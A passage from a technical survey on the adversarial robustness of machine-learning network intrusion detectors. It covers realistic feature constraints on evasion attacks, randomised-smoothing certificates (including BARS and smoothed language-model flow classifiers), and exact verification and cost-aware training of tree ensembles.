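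### Choosing which features an attack may change

Many studies, including TIKI-TAKA, try to keep attacks realistic by changing only features that seem unnecessary for the attack. Leaving the other features fixed can make the feature values contradict each other. Suppose the first and last packets of a flow travel in the forward direction. The flow's duration then equals the sum of the gaps between forward packets, so raising the average gap by 20% makes the flow 20% longer and lowers the number of packets per second. TIKI-TAKA's attacks can change the average forward gap but not the packet rate.

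Zhang and colleagues also check each altered record and count violations as failed attacks. One rule requires the mean plus or minus the standard deviation to stay between the minimum and the maximum. Real traffic can break this rule. For example, gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 9 seconds have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the mean minus the standard deviation is below the minimum of 1. The check can therefore reject flows that are possible, and the fixed features still let some impossible flows through.

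Awad and colleagues instead used an importance ranking and held the top-ranked features fixed. Vitorino and colleagues describe the Polymorphic attack, which similarly preserves the features that best separate an attack from benign traffic and uses a generative network to alter the rest.

An importance score measures how much a feature helps a model predict the label, not whether the attack needs that feature. A web attack may work only on port 80, but if most benign flows in the data also use port 80, the port will have little importance. An attack tool's default packet size may identify the tool perfectly in a dataset, even though the attacker could change that size without affecting the attack. Importance also depends on which other features are present. If packet count and byte count carry nearly the same information, a tree model may rely on one and give the other a low score. An attack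 that fixes the first and freely changes the second can then produce impossible packet sizes.

A feature also cannot always be classed as functional or non-functional. In the Slowloris example, the attacker can change the longest gap to 28 seconds but not to 32. The limit comes from the server's timeout setting, which does not appear in the flow records, so no score computed from those records alone can reveal it.

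Preventing the attack from changing the most important features also tends to make the detector look robust, since those features influence the decision most. In the two-feature example from earlier sections, excluding $b$ because it has the larger weight would increase the smallest successful change from 0.36 to 0.6. However, the attack may change the remaining features in ways that no real flow allows, which makes the detector look less robust. Readers cannot tell from the accuracy figures alone which error is larger.

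PANTS also ranks features by importance, but the ranking only sets the order in which the solver tries to reproduce the proposed values. The rules about packets and permitted changes apply whatever the ranking. Those rules have to come from the protocol, the exporter and knowledge of the attack, and a researcher can test them by running altered attacks in an isolated network. The evasion is real if the attack still works and the newly exported record still passes the complete defence.

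## What can be guaranteed: noise-based certificates and verified tree ensembles

If a detector withstands a set of attacks, this shows only that those attacks found no evasion. A certificate is a proof that no evasion exists within a stated distance of a particular flow. For a classifier $g$, a flow $x$ and a radius $R$, it establishes that

$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2 < R$$

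This guarantee covers even attacks not yet invented, provided the change is smaller than $R$. It does not ensure that the label is right, and a malicious flow that the detector confidently labels benign can have a large certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of flows that the detector labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius.

Exact methods either find a change that evades detection or prove that none exists. Conservative methods may fail to certify a flow even when no such change exists, but they work on much larger models.

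### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a conservative method that turns any classifier into one with certificates. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest radius it can guarantee. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a base classifier on inputs with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. At test time, classify many noisy copies of the input and choose the most common label.
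3. Calculate a lower confidence bound $p$ on the probability that a noisy copy receives that label.
4. If $p$ is above one half, certify the radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. It falls to 0.06 at $p = 0.6$ and rises to 0.58 at $p = 0.99$.

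The proof considers what an attacker's change $\delta$ does to the vote. The change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all base classifiers that give the original label with probability $p$, the one that suffers most has a straight decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. For that classifier, the probability of the original label falls to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

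This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and every other base classifier does at least as well.

The two-feature detector from earlier sections is linear, so its certificate is exact. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ changes the score $3a + 4b - 2$ by a standard deviation of 1.25. The malicious flow scores 1.8, so 92.5% of its noisy copies trigger an alarm. The radius is therefore 0.25 × 1.44 = 0.36, which equals the flow's true distance from the boundary.

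In practice, the defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample. If 925 of 1,000 copies trigger an alarm, the lower bound on $p$ at 99.9% confidence is about 0.895, which lowers the certified radius to 0.31. Even if all the copies agree, their number limits the radius. At the same confidence, 200 copies can certify at most 1.83$\sigma$, and reaching 4$\sigma$ takes about 100,000.

Certifying larger radii also lowers accuracy. On the large image dataset ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, with an ordinary accuracy of 44%.

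An attacker who stays within the radius cannot change the winning label but may be able to make the vote so close that the detector abstains. If the operator lets those flows pass, the attacker has evaded detection. If the operator treats every abstention as an alarm, some ordinary flows will trigger false alarms.

### Why training on noise is not enough

The theorem holds however the base classifier was trained, because the guarantee comes from the vote at test time. It applies to the voting classifier, not to the base network inside it. The defences by Roshan and Zafar and by Awad and colleagues train on noisy flows but do not vote at test time, so they have no certificate.

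Training on noisy flows can do little to stop some attacks. In *BARS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) retrained ACID, a neural network that sorts flows into benign traffic and several kinds of attack, on flows with ordinary Gaussian noise. PGD's success rate on password-guessing flows fell from 100% to 48%, but an attack that uses a generative network still succeeded every time.

Voting without noise training gives valid certificates, but often few of them. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, fine-tuned two language models to classify flow records written as text. On two datasets, the models' certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was 14% to 57% after ordinary training and 68% to 100% after training on noisy flows.

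### Different noise for different features

Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every feature, so a single sensitive feature can limit the radius for all of them. BARS learns a separate noise level $w_i$ for each feature. In its linear version, the certified region is an ellipsoid:

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{w_i}\right)^2 < \big(\Phi^{-1}(p)\big)^2$$

For example, if two features have noise levels of 0.25 and 0.05 and $p = 0.9$, an attacker who changes only the first needs to move it by at least 0.32, while a change of 0.064 may be enough for the second. BARS first adjusts the relative noise levels so that noisy copies fall near the decision boundary, then adjusts the overall scale to maximise the average radius.

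The table shows average radii for ACID on four classes from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Each radius is an average over features, and flows that the smoothed detector misclassified or could not certify count as zero.

| Traffic | Ordinary smoothing | BARS, linear version |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.312 | 0.395 |
| FTP password guessing | 0.111 | 0.134 |
| Denial-of-service flood | 0.141 | 0.162 |
| Botnet | 0.342 | 0.407 |

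The method is fast enough for some live uses. Certifying 10,000 benign flows, with 10,000 noisy copies of each, took about 30 seconds on one graphics card.

However, these certificates depend on how the detector chooses the noise. Wang and colleagues learned separate noise levels for each traffic class, but a working detector does not know the class of an incoming flow. If it chose the noise based on an initial prediction, an attacker who changed that prediction would also change the noise, and the proof would no longer apply.

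A more flexible version of BARS also changes the shape of the noise distribution, and its reported radii are larger. Its theorem compares the original flow under one kind of noise with the altered flow under a second kind that depends on the attacker's change. A detector that does not know the change cannot reproduce the second kind. The larger radii also depend on an approximation to the normal distribution function. With the exact function, the radii were smaller than the linear version's in nine of ten tests.

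BARS also certified Kitsune, an anomaly detector trained only on benign traffic, but only for flows that Kitsune had accepted as benign. These certificates protect such flows from becoming false alarms, but they do not show that Kitsune would still catch malicious flows.

### Noise only where the attacker has control

Li restricts the noise to features that an attacker can set directly, such as the size and number of outgoing packets, so the certificate covers only changes to those features. To cover an attacker who can change each of $k$ features by up to $\epsilon$, the L2 radius must be at least $\epsilon\sqrt{k}$. The table gives certified accuracy at that radius for $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.25$.

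| Dataset | Controllable features | Radius needed | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.187 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 25 of 82 | 0.250 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 (smart devices) | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

The RT-IoT2022 results required four noisy training copies of each flow. With two copies, as on the other datasets, certified accuracy was below 4%. The test sets had only 120 to 168 flows each because every noisy copy has to go through a language model. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the smoothed models were 79% and 82% accurate, compared with about 84% for a model without noise training.

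When training and testing used the same kind of noise, restricting the noise was not clearly better than adding it to every feature. At a radius of 0.05, LLaMA3-8B's certified accuracy on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was 76% with restricted noise and 57% with noise on all features. On HIKARI-2021, it was 82% with restricted noise and 99% with noise on all features. When Li trained the model with restricted noise and tested it with noise on all features, its certified accuracy on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was 4%.

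The restricted certificate assumes that all other features stay fixed. In real traffic, an attacker who sends more packets also changes the flow's timing statistics, which Li counts as only indirectly controllable. This change can fall outside the certificate even if the directly controlled features stay within the radius.

Certifying changes to packets would avoid this problem, but inserting a single packet can alter many features at once. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues) addresses attacks that combine padding, delays and inserted dummy packets.

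### Exact verification of tree ensembles

Randomised smoothing also works on tree ensembles. Li's XGBoost and LightGBM models, trained without noise, had certified accuracies between 37% and 80% at a radius of 0.05. But trees also allow an exact calculation. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) formulated it as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

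As an invented example, suppose three trees vote, each with a single split. The first labels a flow malicious if $a$ is above 0.4, the second if $b$ is above 0.3, and the third if $b$ is above 0.1. The flow at (0.6, 0.5) gets three malicious votes. Let $q_i$ be 1 if tree $i$ votes "benign" and 0 if it does not. The smallest L2 change that wins a benign majority solves

$$\min\ 0.04\,q_1 + 0.04\,q_2 + 0.12\,q_3 \quad \text{such that} \quad q_1+q_2+q_3 \ge 2, \quad q_3 \le q_2, \quad q_i \in \{0,1\}$$

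The objective is the squared length of the change. Lowering $a$ to 0.4 contributes $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and so does lowering $b$ to 0.3. Lowering $b$ to 0.1 contributes $0.4^2 = 0.16$, which is 0.12 more. The constraint $q_3 \le q_2$ is needed because any $b$ that meets the third tree's threshold also meets the second's. The best solution evades the first two trees at (0.4, 0.3), with a length of $\sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.28$, so no shorter change can evade this ensemble.

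Larger trees need a variable for each split and each leaf, with constraints that make exactly one leaf per tree active. A researcher can add linear rules about the features, such as allowing only one protocol per flow. Packet rate is harder to include because it is a ratio.

The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Kantchelian and colleagues did solve it for ordinary ensembles that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, including one with 1,000 boosted trees. The tree ensembles were among the most accurate models they compared, but also the easiest to evade.

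They then hardened the boosted trees with more than 11 million adversarial examples that changed at most 28 pixels each. Evading the hardened model required changing more pixels than evading any other model in the comparison, but it was easier to evade than the original by the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances. The exact search on this model had not finished after a day, so they reported the best evasions found within an hour. These show that evasion is possible at those distances, but closer evasions may exist.

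### Training trees with the attacker's costs

The smallest change may not take the least effort. In the three-tree example, suppose lowering $a$ takes 5 units of effort per unit of change and lowering $b$ takes 1. Moving both features by 0.2 then takes 1.2 units of effort, while lowering $b$ alone by 0.4 takes 0.4, although it is the larger change.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) includes such differences in training. For each feature, an expert sets how far an attacker could realistically lower or raise the value. When the algorithm considers a split, it identifies the training examples that an attacker could move across the threshold. If the attacker can lower a feature by 0.2 but raise it by only 0.05, a split at 0.5 has this problem for examples between 0.45 and 0.70. The algorithm assigns each of these examples to whichever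 side makes the split worse, then chooses the split that best separates the classes under those assignments.

In a test on Twitter spam links, the minimum cost of evading the best model was 10.6 times that of evading an ordinarily trained model. An exact solver calculated these costs using weights that matched the assumptions in training. If an attacker can cheaply change a feature that the weights treat as expensive, the real gain is smaller.

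Chen and colleagues also tested the algorithm on four standard datasets, with the same limit for every feature. For boosted trees, the smallest L-infinity change that fooled the model grew to 2.78 times its original size on average. But on one genetic dataset, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 89.6% and the false-positive rate rose from 2.6% to 7.4%. Fooling a random forest on another dataset required changes almost four times as large, partly because the forest rarely predicted the smaller class. Its accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 90.5% for always predicting the larger class.

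Cost-aware training does not itself prove anything about a particular flow. The proof comes from running the solver on the finished model.

### Why a certified radius may not match the threat

A radius in scaled features does not distinguish changes that leave an attack working from changes that would ruin it. If the longest flow in the data lasts 120 seconds, a radius of 0.32 covers changes in duration of up to 38 seconds, which would ruin some attacks. But an attacker can usually switch the source port from 1,024 to 60,000 without affecting the attack, and this moves a min-max scaled port number by about 0.9. Flipping a TCP flag stored as 0 or 1 is a change of 1, larger than any radius Li could certify with $\sigma = 0.25$. If the detector uses such features, the certificate does not cover changes to them that leave the attack working.

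BARS and cost-aware training can both give each feature its own limit, but BARS bases its limits on how much change the detector tolerates, not on how difficult that change is for an attacker to make.

A certificate for one classifier also does not necessarily cover the stages around it. Suppose a filter rounds each feature to the nearest quarter, and a smoothed detector then certifies the rounded flow to a radius of 0.2. If an attacker lowers a feature from 0.38 to 0.37, its rounded value falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which is a larger change than the certificate covers. In a pipeline with a fast path, as in AMDS, an attacker might bypass the certified classifier. A certified alarm protects the whole pipeline only if the certified stage receives every original record and no other stage can cancel its alarm.

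Randomised smoothing can cover a complete pipeline, because its theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier. The defender adds noise to the original record, runs each noisy copy through every stage and takes a vote over the final labels. Li, for example, treats clipping values and converting them to text as part of the base classifier. Running thousands of copies of each flow through a slow stage, such as a diffusion filter, could take too long for live traffic. Smoothing cannot cover a query detector like the one in TIKI-TAKA, because the detector's decision also depends on earlier flows.
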